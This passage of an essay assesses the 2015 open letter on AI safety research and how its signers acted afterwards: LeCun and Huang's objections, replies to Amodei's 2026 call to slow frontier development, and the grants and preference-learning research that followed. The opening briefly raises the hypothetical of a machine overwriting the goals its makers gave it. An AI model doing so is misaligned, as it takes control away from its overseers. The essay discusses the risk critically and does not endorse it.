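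This answers a question Russell asked in 2015, whether a machine might overwrite the goals its makers gave it. It doesn't address his other worry, because engineers would still have to list the right costs, and those costs wouldn't protect people from harms the engineers hadn't thought of. LeCun thinks engineers would work this out by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. Whether or not he is right, he is working on how to make machines do what people want, and the letter fits people who think that job is manageable as well as people who are terrified.

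In July 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and three academics published *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* in the magazine Noema. They argued that species usually die out because a competitor takes their resources or hunts them, and that AI is badly placed to do either because it depends on people to mine metals, run power stations and make chips. They also thought talk of extinction was harmful because it drew regulators' and researchers' attention away from surveillance, disinformation and the misuse of military AI.

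The argument about dependence holds only as long as the dependence lasts, and the people he disagrees with expect robots to end it. The argument about distraction is a claim about priorities, which the letter does not rank. Surveillance and disinformation are also pitfalls, so a signer who wants research on those rather than on extinction is still acting consistently with the letter.

Huang comes slightly closer to opposing the research than any other prominent signer. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and complained that Amodei thought it so frightening that only his own company should build it. Huang argued that anyone who wants AI to be safe should develop it in the open. In January 2026 he went further, saying that talk of the end of the world was doing damage by scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

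Huang sells the chips those investments pay for, and he would gain from almost any policy that encourages them. But his objections were to pessimism and secrecy, and he named safety as something the money would buy. Breaking with the letter would mean saying that making AI robust isn't worth the money, and he said nearly the opposite. He opposes the politics that later grew up around some of his fellow signers.

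### Replies to Amodei in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he argued that companies should improve AI more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading laboratories with the same access as employees, that companies coordinate, and that governments eventually reach a global agreement. Amodei is not among the letter's published names, but at least two prominent signers responded to him.

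Musk replied to Dario Amodei's essay by writing "Dario is right". According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Hassabis said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", that the details still needed work, and that it was in line with Google DeepMind's own call for an industry-wide standards body.

Neither reply included a commitment. Altman, who is not a published signer either, promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators. The blogger Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that Musk's three words had required no sacrifice from him, and that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the idea after President Trump rejected it. Grech wrote only five days after the essay appeared, which is early to fault anyone for silence. His first point is stronger, because Musk runs one of the laboratories that would have to slow down and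 could have made Altman's promise in one more sentence.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Amodei as saying that the systems of 2023 weren't powerful enough to act coherently in the world, which is why he thought the Pause letter premature. If he is right, Musk supported a slowdown three years too early, then built a rival laboratory while a slowdown wasn't yet needed. That is less inconsistent than it looks, but Musk probably wasn't following any such plan.

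None of this counts for or against the January letter, whose signers made no recommendation about pace. A signer could have welcomed Amodei's essay or strongly opposed it without contradicting the letter.

### Whether signing cost anything

Grech's charge against Musk applies more strongly to the January 2015 letter, which did not require signers to spend money, delay a product or publish anything. Hassabis kept building AI at Google and LeCun kept building it at Facebook, while their employers got some credit for responsibility without giving anything up.

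Dewey, the signer best placed to see the letter's effect on companies, reported little. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), he said that much of the research at big technology companies was still aimed at improving performance. He compared the field to a nuclear plant, where some engineers make the reactor more efficient and a safety engineer makes sure that it doesn't blow up. He said this six months after the letter, which was too soon to expect new laboratories, but someone could have announced one by then.

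In their defence, the signers asked only for research, and research followed. The link between the letter and the first grants is unusually well documented. Researchers signed, Musk said that their agreement had persuaded him, and his money went to 37 teams. Open Philanthropy regarded the programme as the first that explicitly set out to pay mainstream academics for this work. The Future of Life Institute has claimed that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico meeting, and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. The first claim is roughly right about university departments, but MIRI and Bostrom's institute had been working on the subject for years. The second is slightly exaggerated, since a dozen people with biographies in the conference booklet are on neither published list.

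Russell went furthest. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to make sure that AI systems benefit people, and he has run it ever since alongside his campaigning. By 2023 he thought it had become more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. He told TIME that he was still more optimistic overall than ten years earlier, because governments had begun to listen.

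Christiano's work probably had the largest effect. His FLI grant was for systems that behave as a human operator would have wanted without needing approval for every step. In 2017 he and five others, including Legg and Amodei, published a practical method for teaching a machine what people want when nobody can write the goal down. Two of the six had signed the letter. In their method, a person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program learns to predict which behaviour people prefer, and the machine learns to behave in ways that program rates highly.

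Companies later used the same method to turn language models that merely continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT. So the research the signers asked for helped make AI more useful and better behaved, but it also helped start the commercial race that frightened Bengio. Critics of safety research inside AI companies cite this case, and they have a point, although someone would probably have found another way to make chatbots pleasant to use.

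The reply is therefore correct, but it covers less than it seems to. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the first grants, and most of the money went to universities and non-profits. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM, whose names made the list impressive, did not pay for that round. Some companies that signers founded or worked for have since built large safety teams, but by then they had customers to keep and regulators to satisfy, so it is hard to credit the 2015 letter with much of that.
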